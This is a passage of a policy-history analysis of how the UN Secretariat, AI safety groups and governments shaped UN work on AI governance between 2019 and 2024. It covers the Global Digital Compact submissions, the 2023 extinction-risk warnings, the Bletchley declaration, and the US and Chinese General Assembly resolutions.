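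Guterres appointed Amandeep Singh Gill as his Envoy on Technology on 10 June 2022, nearly six months before ChatGPT was released. The date comes from the library record of the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints Amandeep Singh Gill of India Envoy on Technology* (2022). Gill took over from an acting envoy, Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *UN Secretary-General Appoints Professor Amandeep Singh Gill as his Envoy on Technology* (2022). Gill's office ran the consultations on the Compact, housed the Advisory Body's secretariat and carried out its risk survey, and he was a member of the Advisory Body. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which succeeded the envoy's office, lists the Advisory Body, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue under one heading in its website menu, as shown on its page *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*.

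This continuity helps explain how an advisory body that Guterres had proposed in 2020 could start work within months of his announcing it in 2023, and why older projects kept returning. In his Security Council statement, Guterres listed the principles on autonomous weapons and UNESCO's ethics recommendation among the UN's existing "entry points" to AI governance, and Gill had worked on both subjects.

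The case for Secretariat leadership does not explain why the Secretariat began to warn about advanced AI. Gill had directed the work of the 2019 panel, whose report does not discuss loss of control. Four years later, Guterres was speaking of existential risk, with Gill as his technology adviser. Since both men had also been involved in 2019, something outside the Secretariat probably caused the change in language. Guterres himself credited AI's developers and scientists with the warning.

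Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026 after ten years. His successor starts on 1 January 2027, the year the Compact comes up for review. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) call the choice of successor critical to how the UN handles AI. If a Secretary-General's priorities matter as much as they believe, the UN's work on AI should visibly change under someone with different priorities.

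## The case that AI scientists, companies and safety groups led the change

When Guterres began to speak of existential risk in 2023, he attributed the idea to the people who build AI. Those who credit outsiders with the change go further, arguing that researchers, companies and safety groups alarmed the UN about advanced AI and also supplied many of the designs it later used.

Much of the record fits this account. Safety researchers sent the 2019 panel a plan for an intergovernmental panel on AI. One safety group helped design the Advisory Body, and two wrote to Gill's office about AI safety shortly before Guterres published his policy brief of May 2023. Outsiders had access to the UN, but that does not show that the UN acted because of them, since officials receive far more advice than they use and often hear the same idea from several sources.

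### The Future of Life Institute and the Road map

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was the civil society champion for AI at the Secretariat's round tables. In that role it worked with the governments of Finland and France, UNESCO, the UN data laboratory Global Pulse and the office of Fabrizio Hochschild, a special adviser to Guterres. According to FLI's *Global AI governance at the UN*, the six recommended the advisory body on AI that Guterres then announced in the Road map.

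The partners gave the body three purposes:

- to build capacity around the world for developing and using AI;
- to make global discussions of AI more representative and inclusive;
- to use AI in support of the Sustainable Development Goals.

The United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence*, a one-page summary of this part of the Road map, lists the same three purposes in the same words. None of them concerns loss of control or catastrophic misuse. FLI had views on both, having drawn up the Asilomar Principles three years earlier. Either it chose not to press those views or its partners did not accept them, and the published purposes are consistent with both.

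FLI can therefore claim a share in creating the Advisory Body, but the body it helped to propose belonged to the development agenda.

### Earlier advice and private contacts

While the 2019 panel was still at work, academics had already sent it a proposal for governing AI that did take loss of control into account. Kemp, Cihon and five colleagues at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and a centre for AI governance in Oxford wrote the paper, *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*. They were concerned about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a system that performs as well as an average human on most cognitive tests and economically relevant tasks. They wrote that such a system could do "catastrophic damage", by accident or through misuse, if its values did not match those of society.

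They suggested three institutions:

- **A coordinator of international AI law**, which would connect the rules that shipping, road traffic and other bodies were already writing, and start treaties on neglected subjects.
- **An Intergovernmental Panel on AI**, which would measure and forecast the progress of AI. It would publish an assessment every three years and quick reports on special issues.
- **A UN AI research organisation**, which would use government money to build AI for public purposes and, as a secondary goal, do basic research as safely as possible.

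Safety researchers gave the UN a warning and a plan for an expert panel more than five years before states adopted the Compact, but the 2019 digital cooperation panel used neither. The plan built on an international panel that Canada and France had already announced. Kemp and colleagues welcomed that panel and wanted it to become truly intergovernmental and to cover weapons.

A more direct claim of influence comes from the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank that opened in Geneva in 2021 to work with the UN on global catastrophic risks. In a 2022 review of its first year, it wrote that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, with staff of the Cambridge centre and FLI, had helped to introduce the concept of existential risk into *Our Common Agenda*, the 2021 report in which Guterres proposed the Compact. It said they had done so "thanks to their personal contacts" in the Secretary-General's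 office.

This claim deserves some weight because it identifies a document, several people and a route. But the institute was describing other people's work, in a text that also asked sympathetic donors for money. Even if the claim is right, the success was general, since Guterres did not list AI among the threats there.

The review also acknowledges that the institute worked on risk in general instead of AI or engineered diseases, partly to avoid being branded "too partisan". The institute had found that talk of existential risk put off officials who wanted to focus on progress. It also had to adapt to each UN agency's own narrative, such as security, development or human rights. So the wording a safety group uses when it writes to the UN about development is poor evidence of its priorities.

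### The submissions of early 2023

Gill's office invited written contributions on the Compact, and FLI and the Simon Institute both sent one.

#### The Future of Life Institute

FLI addressed its letter to Gill in March 2023 and confined it to AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), its main requests were these:

- **Safety research.** Companies and governments should move resources into it, since the sums were tiny beside those for deploying AI products. Some of the money should build research capacity in countries that had little.
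- **Risk management.** Every organisation that builds or uses AI should look for harms and deal with them. Laboratories might secure their systems in graded levels, as biologists do with dangerous germs, and protect whistle-blowers.
- **An advisory body.** All states should have a forum for any question about AI. FLI pointed out that 67 UN members were outside the treaty talks on autonomous weapons, and that those talks could not cover non-military uses or arms races.
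- **A panel of AI experts.** It would produce consensus assessments, "much like" the IPCC. If that worked, later efforts might design an agency modelled on the IAEA to act on AI safety.
- **A share of the profits.** The UN should study the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extreme profits.
- **Loyalty.** An AI system should serve the interests of its user ahead of those of the company that made it.

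FLI tied nearly all of this to the Sustainable Development Goals. It said the expert panel, for example, would help the UN "advance its sustainability agenda". The words "existential" and "extinction" do not appear in the letter, although FLI existed largely because of such risks and would soon say so to a much larger audience.

#### The Simon Institute

The Simon Institute's *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models* is shorter and more technical. Foundation models are large systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, that people can adapt to many tasks. The institute explained to UN officials that developers "grow" these systems more than they design them. When developers add computing power, the models gain abilities that nobody can predict, and even the engineers do not know how a model reaches its conclusions. This makes it difficult to align the models with human intentions.

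The institute held three workshops and read the other submissions received by the end of January 2023. It then chose a subject that would complement those submissions, which suggests that few earlier contributors had written about foundation models in any depth.

It made four recommendations. The UN should train AI experts from poorer countries and hire specialists in forecasting AI. Governments should agree on independent audits of advanced systems, an industry then largely confined to the United States and Britain. Companies and states should report incidents of harm in a common format, with protection for whistle-blowers. Standards bodies should write safety standards that different legal systems could use.

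Like FLI, the institute borrowed from the nuclear field for the audits, but more modestly. It had in mind the IAEA's Regulatory Cooperation Forum, which has no inspectors and serves as a place for national nuclear regulators to exchange experience.

#### The consultation of 25 organisations

The Future of Life Institute also recruited 41 people from 25 organisations for its *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Governance for the Global Digital Compact* (2023), including DeepMind, the OECD, Brookings, Chile's national AI centre and the Simon Institute. In March the participants submitted 224 ideas through a survey, cast 458 votes on principles and actions, and discussed the results in a one-hour call.

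Their broad principles were to reduce risks, be transparent, hold someone accountable, treat people fairly and share the benefits. They wanted the UN to create a body similar to the IPCC, a database of AI accidents and agreed procedures for incidents involving autonomous weapons. They also thought the UN should consider a ban on launching nuclear weapons without human control. An IAEA for AI appears only in a footnote, as an idea from the literature.

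The consultation offers only partly independent support for FLI's proposals. FLI was one of the 25 participants, and several of the top-ranked proposals, including those on the expert panel, the advisory body and safety research, repeat its letter to Gill almost word for word. Still, the votes show that other participants found these ideas acceptable.

Two other results make it unlikely that the AI governance field ran an organised campaign. Of 34 responses to a question about the Compact, 52.9 per cent came from people who had not known about the process, and the same share did not plan to make their own submission. Some said they had no staff to follow UN processes and could not tell whether a submission would matter. Participants also advised the UN against writing more principles without incentives to follow them, because companies could use such principles to "ethics-wash" their work.

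### The public warnings of 2023

Three public statements reached far more people than any submission.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and calling on governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. The signatories asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" FLI had put no such question to Gill that month. More than 30,000 people joined the call, according to FLI's *FLI Recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit*. None of the leading laboratories paused.

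On 22 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international agency in a post titled *Governance of superintelligence*. They expected the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI. It would cover any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test for safety and restrict how companies used a model. They wanted it to concentrate on existential risk and let others handle weaker systems and questions such as what an AI may say.

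On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their support made it hard to dismiss the worry as coming from people who did not understand the technology.

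The order of events helps to separate the influence of one statement from that of another.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | FLI writes to Gill |
| 22 March | Open letter on a pause |
| April | FLI publishes its consultation |
| 22 May | OpenAI's proposal for an agency |
| May | Guterres's policy brief on the Compact |
| 30 May | Statement on extinction risk |
| 12 June | Guterres compares AI with nuclear war and favours an agency |

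The extinction statement probably came too late to explain why Guterres raised existential risk in the policy brief. It very likely did affect his press briefing of 12 June, thirteen days after the statement, when he repeated its comparison with nuclear war in closely matching words and credited scientists and experts with it. The briefing is the strongest evidence that outsiders supplied the alarm.

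OpenAI's proposal is a weaker candidate. Guterres said in June that several groups had already discussed an agency, and FLI had mentioned one to his technology envoy two months before Altman's post. Altman made the idea famous, but it made little progress at the UN.

### Signs of effect on UN policy

The submissions may have influenced Guterres's policy brief of May 2023, which he published weeks after Gill's office received them. Two of its proposals resemble what the safety groups had written. FLI had complained about the gap between spending on safety and on products, and Guterres asked states to consider reserving a minimum share of AI investment for governance and alignment. The Simon Institute had said that developers could not reliably align foundation models with human values and had called for tools to interpret them, and Guterres asked for joint research to make AI interpretable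 and "aligned with human values". AI researchers had used such phrases for years, so officials could have found them elsewhere, but both ideas were new to UN digital policy.

The institutions in the brief match the safety groups' proposals less well. FLI had asked for an expert panel in its letter and again through its consultation, but Guterres left it out of the brief, along with the auditors' forum and the Windfall Clause. He did ask for an advisory body, but he had already announced one in 2020. States eventually adopted the expert panel design that the Secretariat had passed over when safety groups proposed it in the spring of 2023. Judging whether the groups had more success later requires looking at the Advisory Body's interim report and the drafts of the Compact.

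The Simon Institute narrowed its work to AI in 2023, followed the Compact negotiations throughout 2024 and responded to successive drafts, according to Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. It taught courses on AI governance to UN missions in New York, in English and French, briefed diplomats in Geneva and privately advised individual policymakers. Such teaching may matter more than lobbying for delegations without an AI specialist. But Digital Watch does not link any clause of the Compact to the institute, and outsiders can check little about its private advice.

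Experts were also still working out what a scientific panel should do after diplomats had put one in the text. In the summer of 2024, months after the zero draft, the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, and Oxford's Martin School brought specialists together to discuss the subject. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) observed that there had been "surprisingly little public discussion" of how to reach scientific agreement on AI's risks, even as governments pursued "quiet diplomacy". It considered the task harder than for climate change, because AI's effects are more difficult to measure and more entangled in rivalry between states. If outside experts had led the design of the panel, that debate would probably have come first.

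In the risk survey that the United Nations carried out for the Advisory Body, AI developers were no more alarmed than other respondents, such as lawyers and officials. The 127 of 348 respondents who reported technical expertise in training or developing AI rated their concern about harm from AI in the next 18 months at 3.95 out of 5 on average, against 4.00 for the rest, and they worried less about most of the particular harms listed. The famous signatories of the 2023 warnings therefore influenced the UN through their standing, rather than as representatives of a more frightened profession.

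Guterres gave a different emphasis when the Advisory Body finished its work in September 2024. In the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*, he recalled launching the body as generative AI "exploded in popularity", to study how to share the benefits and deal with the challenges. He mentioned immediate and long-term risks, and the concentration of AI's power in a few countries and companies. Public enthusiasm for chatbots would have put AI on the UN's agenda even without the open letters, which had more influence on which dangers officials discussed.

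### The charge of industry influence

Many critics thought the warnings had too much influence, and their objections began before the UN became involved. FLI's pause letter had cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written the paper, replied within days. They argued that the letter dwelt on imaginary future minds while companies were already exploiting workers, taking other people's data and gathering power. They said regulators should deal with what companies were doing now.

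Some also suspected the companies' motives. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises it, and large companies can bear inspection and licensing rules more easily than small ones. OpenAI's proposal partly addressed the second concern by exempting less capable systems. But a company can call for a distant world agency at little expense compared with what it may have to spend to comply with a law that is about to apply. Two days after the proposal, Altman said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with its planned AI law. He withdrew the remark that week.

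In the Compact process, critics objected mainly to the role given to companies. The Transnational Institute (TNI), a research and advocacy group in Amsterdam, belonged to an alliance that urged decision-makers to "reject corporate capture of global governance", according to TNI's *Building a global movement*. A related coalition asked for stronger human rights commitments and for countries to be able to build their own digital infrastructure and economies. These groups worried about who owned the technology and who wrote the rules, and a scientific panel on risk could leave both questions unaddressed.

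#### Seats and money

The Advisory Body's membership gives the critics some support. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI reported that Guterres chose its members from more than 2,000 nominations and that they included senior employees of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. Few groups outside government had comparable access.

The UN experts did not follow the industry's public requests, though. They declined to recommend the agency that OpenAI's leaders wanted, and wrote in their final report that leaving governance to a few developers, or to the countries that host them, would be deeply unfair to everyone else. One member, Nazneen Rajani, wrote about the report for *Fortune* under a headline saying that Big Tech and rich nations were hijacking AI development, according to slides published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency. A critic could answer that companies also gained, since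 the proposed bodies could not compel them to do anything.

The documented funding shows no sign that AI companies paid for the work. The Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2025) lists the donors to the UN fund that supported the Advisory Body. They were nine governments (the Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates) and three private organisations (the Gates Foundation, Omidyar Network and Co-Develop). Together they had committed $8.2 million to all of the fund's projects by April 2025. Two of the private donors owe their wealth to earlier technology companies, Microsoft and eBay, but no AI developer is on the list.

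A small circle of donors who share the safety groups' concerns funded them. In its first year, the Simon Institute asked for about $600,000 from effective altruist funds, which try to direct money to where it will do the most good, and received $46,000. It also signed agreements worth a total of 80,000 Swiss francs with the Swiss government and a Geneva science-policy body. By July 2022 it had received $820,000 from the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and over $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, an encyclopedia entry on an effective altruism site. Open Philanthropy's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance General Support* records a further grant of $1,461,194 over two years, which the funder classed under risks from advanced AI.

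Jaan Tallinn, the FLI co-founder on the Advisory Body, connects several of these organisations. He paid for a later round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). This does not establish whose money the fund had passed to the Simon Institute by 2022, but it does show how few people and donors stood behind the safety groups at the UN. That is a fair reason to ask whom the groups spoke for, and there is better evidence for this concern than for the separate complaint of industry capture.

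#### The argument that the harms converge

The Simon Institute answered the charge of distraction in its submission, before the dispute peaked. It argued that the problems of AI "converge". It described bias, surveillance, misinformation, lost privacy and growing inequality as present risks of foundation models, and the loss of human control over critical infrastructure as a future one. It attributed all of them to unaccountable developers and models that nobody could interpret. People worried about discrimination and people worried about runaway AI could therefore both ask for audits, incident reports, whistle-blower protection and better tools for seeing inside a model.

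Kemp and colleagues had told the 2019 panel something similar. They described near-term and long-term challenges as "intricately intertwined", because how governments handled the first would shape their options for the second. They added that the long-term effects could far outweigh other concerns, a ranking the critics reject.

The argument works well for some harms. The skills an auditor uses to find out why a model refuses loans to one ethnic group would also help determine whether it deceives its operators. A public register of incidents serves both purposes too. This is an advantage in a negotiation among 193 governments, because delegations that disagree about the risk of human extinction can still vote for the same register.

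It works less well for harms that occur when AI does exactly what its owner wants. A government that buys facial recognition to track dissidents has no alignment problem, and the system's makers may understand it perfectly. Market power is even harder to address, because audits do not change who owns the data centres and may strengthen the few rich firms if only they can afford them. FLI's Windfall Clause would spread some of the profits but leave the same firms in control. The critics were right that a policy built around safety could neglect ownership, though the remedies the safety groups proposed to the UN would also have helped many of the people the critics wanted to protect.

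## The case that governments led the change

Safety groups and the Secretariat could make proposals, but only governments could convene the Security Council, table a resolution or adopt the Compact. Those who credit governments say that states used these powers for their own reasons, including to avoid leaving the subject to a rival.

### Natorski's argument

Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, divides AI diplomacy into three stages (setting the agenda, negotiating a text and carrying it out) and finds governments in charge of each. Companies, academics and campaigners take part in almost all of it, but always in the shadow of the state's authority, a metaphor from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf. It fits talks in which everyone may speak but governments can overrule or exclude the other participants.

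Some of the evidence comes from outside the UN. The G7's work on AI advanced when Japan, Italy and Canada held the presidency and put it on the agenda. A group of experts drafted the OECD's 2019 AI principles, but the South Korean chair steered the talks towards a text the United States would accept. States negotiating the Council of Europe's AI treaty shut observers out of the most sensitive stage because American officials did not want governments' positions to become public.

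One or more governments backed every UN Assembly resolution and Council meeting on AI that Natorski lists between July 2023 and April 2025. Companies and campaigners could comment on drafts of the Compact, but delegations negotiated it among themselves. The G77 and China had insisted that states lead the process. The Compact left governments to carry out its commitments in line with their national policies.

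The claim that governments led the change is partly true by definition, since only states vote in the General Assembly. But a government that adopts someone else's idea unchanged has not led the change. Natorski accepts that UN officials, especially Secretary-General Guterres, were very active in setting the agenda, and names him alongside the member states as a promoter of the Pact for the Future. Governments were not early to the subject either. AI came up twice in the Assembly's annual general debate in 2017 and in about 39 speeches in 2023, the first such debate after ChatGPT's release.

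This argument depends on cases where governments acted first or wanted something that nobody had urged on them. The origin of the 2019 panel may be one. The United Arab Emirates told the Security Council in 2023 that five years earlier it and Switzerland had proposed to Guterres the group that became the panel. If that is correct, the process that the Secretariat's supporters trace to Guterres began with two governments.

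### Britain's Security Council meeting, July 2023

Security Council members take turns presiding for a month, and the president can choose a theme. Britain used its turn in July 2023 to hold the meeting on AI at which Guterres spoke. Security Council Report (2023), an independent service that follows the Council, saw the meeting as part of a wider British campaign, which included a white paper on regulation in March and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's announcement in June of a summit on AI safety. In its *July 2023 Monthly Forecast*, the service expected no formal outcome. Britain wanted to draw attention to the subject and to its own role in it.

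The preview also named Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the investor Kai-Fu Lee as the likely outside speakers. The actual speakers were Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Their statements are in the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023).

Clark urged governments not to leave the development of AI to a few competing companies, including his own. He said a system that helps people understand biology might also help them make biological weapons, and he compared building AI to building engines without understanding combustion. He wanted governments to invest in testing, because there was no agreed way yet to test the most advanced systems for misuse or safety.

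Zeng said that current AI had no real understanding and that people should never trust it to make decisions for them. He said that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction, and that it might take decades to give a superintelligence a reason to protect people. He suggested a Council working group on AI, but none of the governments that spoke took up the idea.

| Government | On severe risk | On who should act |
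|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI could help states and others to acquire weapons of mass destruction | Existing organisations, plus a British summit on AI safety |
| United States | AI could worsen conflict through disinformation, cyber-attacks, bias and repression | The Council and other UN bodies, with companies and civil society |
| China | Risks "beyond human control" must not occur | The UN, in a central coordinating role |
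| Russia | The link between AI and threats to peace is "somewhat artificial" | Specialised forums, with no supranational oversight body |
| Brazil | AI could design new pathogens and chemical weapons | Mainly the General Assembly |
| Ghana | Weapons might operate outside human control | The whole UN membership |
| Mozambique | Some models already exceed their makers' understanding and control | Governments, by treaty, if credible evidence of existential risk emerges |
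| Ecuador | Researchers do not know how to ensure that AI will "serve us rather than destroy us" | Governments, through a binding legal framework |

These positions do not divide neatly between rich and poor countries. The American speaker did not mention loss of control. China's ambassador warned of a technology running away "like a wild horse" and wanted people to be able to pause it at critical moments. Ecuador referred to the alignment problem by name.

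The sharper disagreement was over where to discuss AI. Brazil warned against treating it mainly as a security matter and, like Ghana, wanted the wider membership to deal with it. China objected to "exclusive small clubs" through which, it said, certain developed countries sought technological dominance. The choice of forum decides whether governments outside both the Council and the clubs have any say, so they had good reason to want AI discussed in the General Assembly, whether or not they thought the technology was dangerous.

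### China's initiative and the Bletchley summit

China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, its overseas investment programme. On 23 October its UN ambassador sent the text to Guterres, nine days before Britain's summit opened.

The initiative calls for a people-centred approach to AI and asks suppliers to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries that receive their products. According to Natorski, it reserves international cooperation on AI for states, on the basis that all states have equal rights to develop and govern it. Observers saw it as a response to Western initiatives and an offer to developing countries. About 40 states, mostly from the global South, joined the workshops that followed. Chinese experts also present it as a safety measure. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety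 and Governance* (2025), which Zeng co-led, lists it among Chinese documents meant to balance development with safety and address loss of control.

Britain chose a narrower subject. It convened the summit to settle the next steps for developing frontier AI safely, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The 28 participating countries and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) on the first day.

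That text contains both parts of the AI safety agenda. The participants recognised "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. This harm might come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said the developers of frontier AI had a particularly strong responsibility for testing it. In the single paragraph on development, they welcomed policies to help poorer countries build AI capacity but promised no money.

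They also resolved to support an inclusive network of research on frontier AI safety and to sustain an "inclusive global dialogue". These commitments resemble the scientific panel and the dialogue proposed in the Compact's zero draft five months later, although the participants did not ask the UN to create either. China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all accepted the declaration. Rwanda's ambassador had helped run the talks on the Compact until that October.

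The group was smaller on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement on cooperation between governments and AI developers, lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies or company divisions, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The list does not include China or any African or Latin American country.

### Two resolutions in the General Assembly

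The United States took the subject to all 193 member states. American officials said they had negotiated for three months, received comments from more than 120 countries and considered thousands of suggested edits (The National, 2024). They admitted to "lots of heated conversations" and said they had engaged with China, Russia and Cuba (Khaleej Times). The Assembly adopted the text, resolution 78/265, without a vote on 21 March 2024. In a briefing, an American official called it the "first-ever truly global consensus document on AI" (The News International).

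China then held four rounds of consultations on a resolution about capacity-building, which means developing the skills, equipment and institutions a country needs to use AI. The Assembly adopted it as resolution 78/311 on 1 July, again without a vote.

Before the debate, the American draft had 55 government sponsors, including most Western countries but not China. The Chinese draft had 28, all developing countries, as listed in Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024). Natorski sees this as a tendency to split between the global North and South. After the resolutions, the United States and Morocco led a "group of friends" of about 70 countries, while China and Zambia led another of about 80.

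The split was only partial. Ten African governments were among the first sponsors of the American draft, and four of them (Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia) were also among the first sponsors of the Chinese one. By the time each text was adopted, more than 120 countries, now including China, had sponsored the American one, and more than 140 had sponsored the Chinese one. Developing countries did not have to choose between the two powers, and both powers had a reason to offer them something.

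#### The clauses compared

The American text is the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), and the Chinese one is the Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024).

| Subject | 78/265 (United States) | 78/311 (China) |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "safe, secure and trustworthy" | Human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, respectful of human rights and international law, privacy-preserving, oriented to sustainable development, and responsible | The same list as far as international law, followed by "artificial intelligence for good for all" |
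| Risks | A list that includes discrimination, damage to information, loss of privacy, accidents and threats from malicious actors | "Potential risks and challenges", with no list |
| Testing | Encourages testing before release, reporting of incidents and risk management | No clause |
| AI that cannot comply with human rights law | Calls on states to stop using it | Says only that states must respect human rights |
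| Capacity-building | One paragraph with seven points, on skills, connectivity, computing, finance and technology transfer among others | The whole subject, with joint laboratories, training centres and a report from the Secretary-General |
| Military uses | Outside its definition | The resolution "does not touch" them |

"Safe" in both resolutions means ethical, lawful and dependable. The definition does not depend on how capable a system is or whether its operators could stop it, so the same test would apply to a program that sorts benefit claims and to the most advanced model in the world. The American text mentions "advanced artificial intelligence systems" once, at the end of a clause on sharing information. Its clauses on testing and incidents would still help anyone worried about advanced AI, and China's resolution has no comparable clauses.

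The American representative introduced the draft in stronger language, none of which is in the resolution. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* reports that the representative spoke of AI's "many existential challenges" and said that the world must govern the technology "rather than have it govern us".

On capacity-building, the two texts differ mainly in length. Both contain the promise to "bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides between and within countries". Both provide for technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves the technology's owner free to refuse. Neither specifies an amount of money. China's text has firmer follow-up because it requires a report on developing countries' difficulties and how to address them.

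Governments probably could not have agreed on either civilian text without leaving out weapons. In December 2023 the Assembly had adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to four, with eleven abstentions. Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained. A year later a resolution on military AI from the Netherlands and South Korea passed by 159 votes to two, with five abstentions. Leaving out weapons to reach consensus meant that the two civilian texts did not address AI in the control of nuclear weapons, a danger that Brazil, Ecuador and Zeng had all raised in the Security Council.

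#### What each power gained

When a resolution is adopted without a vote, no country is recorded as opposing it. That is valuable to a government that wants others to see it as a leader on AI, and the other power gave up little by allowing it because neither text was binding. Each power also gained something more specific.

The United States got the UN to adopt its vocabulary on AI, and China repeated most of it three months later. The United States also showed that the Assembly could agree on AI without setting up a new organisation. This suited Washington, which was telling the Advisory Body that spring that new panels and funds were premature. Supporters promoted the draft mainly by pointing to AI's uses. The European External Action Service's *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* lists poverty, health, food, climate, energy and education.

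China could present itself as the developing countries' advocate. According to CGTN (2024), China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Assembly that most countries had yet to truly benefit from AI. *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (China Daily, 2024) credited China with a "pivotal role" and described over 140 countries as "saying yes", although that figure was the number of sponsors and the Assembly had not held a vote.

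China also gained a phrase to use against American trade policy. Its resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that on the day of adoption Fu told reporters American actions did not foster such an environment. He also attacked a rule the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict investment in Chinese AI and computer chips. The same phrase had appeared in a long passage on business in paragraph 9 of the American resolution. China gave it a separate paragraph and addressed it to the whole international community. The American draft became public only after most of the negotiation, so China may have asked for the phrase to be included there.

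Fu called the two resolutions complementary and thanked the United States for its help. A spokesman for the American mission said the Chinese resolution furthered the approach the United States had set out in March. The wording of the resolutions gives some support to both views.

According to Natorski, the United States convened a Security Council briefing on AI on 19 December 2024, with two outside experts and again without a vote. The meeting shows that the major powers were still interested in hosting these discussions after the negotiations ended, but it cannot help explain the Compact, which states had adopted three months earlier.

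### Risk among the few, development among all

Rivalry explains the number of texts well, but their content less well. Between October 2023 and July 2024, Britain and the United States each put forward at least one, and China put forward two. Governments competing to lead on the dangers of AI would be expected to try to match the Bletchley declaration in the Assembly, but neither Assembly resolution mentions catastrophic harm or loss of control.

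Defenders of the governments' account can reply that states divided the work. They dealt with severe risk in a small group that included the countries where the leading AI developers are based, and with development in the Assembly, where poorer countries have most of the votes. The lists of sponsors give this reply some support. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 19 were among the first sponsors of the American draft four months later. These countries were probably still worried about catastrophe but thought that the Assembly was the wrong place to address it, or that mentioning it would reduce support for the draft. The United States had also filed its draft under an agenda item on economic and social conferences and put sustainable development in the title, which left little scope for other subjects.

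A small group was also practical, because only governments with AI developers in their countries can easily arrange to test unreleased models. But China has such developers too, so rivalry more likely explains its absence from the safety-testing statement.

The reply is weaker on the motives of poorer countries. Different levels of development and different priorities are no doubt obstacles to cooperation on AI, as the World Internet Conference report says. But Kenya, Nigeria, India and Brazil had accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, and Mozambique and Ecuador had raised existential danger in the Security Council without prompting from a British draft, so it is not obvious that a sentence on severe risk would have offended developing countries. Resistance could have come from a few governments. Natorski finds that Russia, Iran, North Korea and Belarus repeatedly opposed AI texts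 at the UN, and Russia had told the Council that it would take years of expert discussion to establish what the risks were. A few objectors can be enough to keep language out of a text when its sponsor wants it adopted without a vote. The public draft does not show whether the United States proposed stronger language and lost it, or never proposed it.

There is therefore a good case that governments decided where the world discussed AI and how strongly each text described the danger. The case that they were the first to raise the concern is much weaker. When Britain wanted the Council to hear about the risks, it invited a company founder and a scientist to explain them.

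Rivalry between the United States and China also doesn't explain the UN's new institutions, because neither resolution creates a scientific panel or a recurring dialogue on AI. In both, states anticipated the Advisory Body's final report and the Compact. Any evidence that governments led on the institutions has to come from the negotiations over the Compact's drafts.

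## The case that development remained the main subject

Others reject the assumption, common to all the explanations so far, that the UN turned towards AI safety. In their view, the UN made AI part of a concern it had held since the 2019 panel, that poorer countries lacked the technology richer ones had. Delegates and officials added computing power, data and AI skills to the list of what was missing, and began to speak of an "AI divide", as they had long spoken of a "digital divide" between people who can use digital technology and people who cannot. Warnings about advanced AI made the subject prominent, but most governments kept asking the UN for the same things.

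### The G77's position

The G77 has 134 of the UN's 193 members, so when they vote together they can carry any resolution in the General Assembly. The group gave its view of AI on 25 May 2023, at a session on the subject held by the Compact's co-facilitators. Guterres published his policy brief, which suggested a fund for existential risk, that same month, and the one-sentence statement on extinction came out on 30 May.

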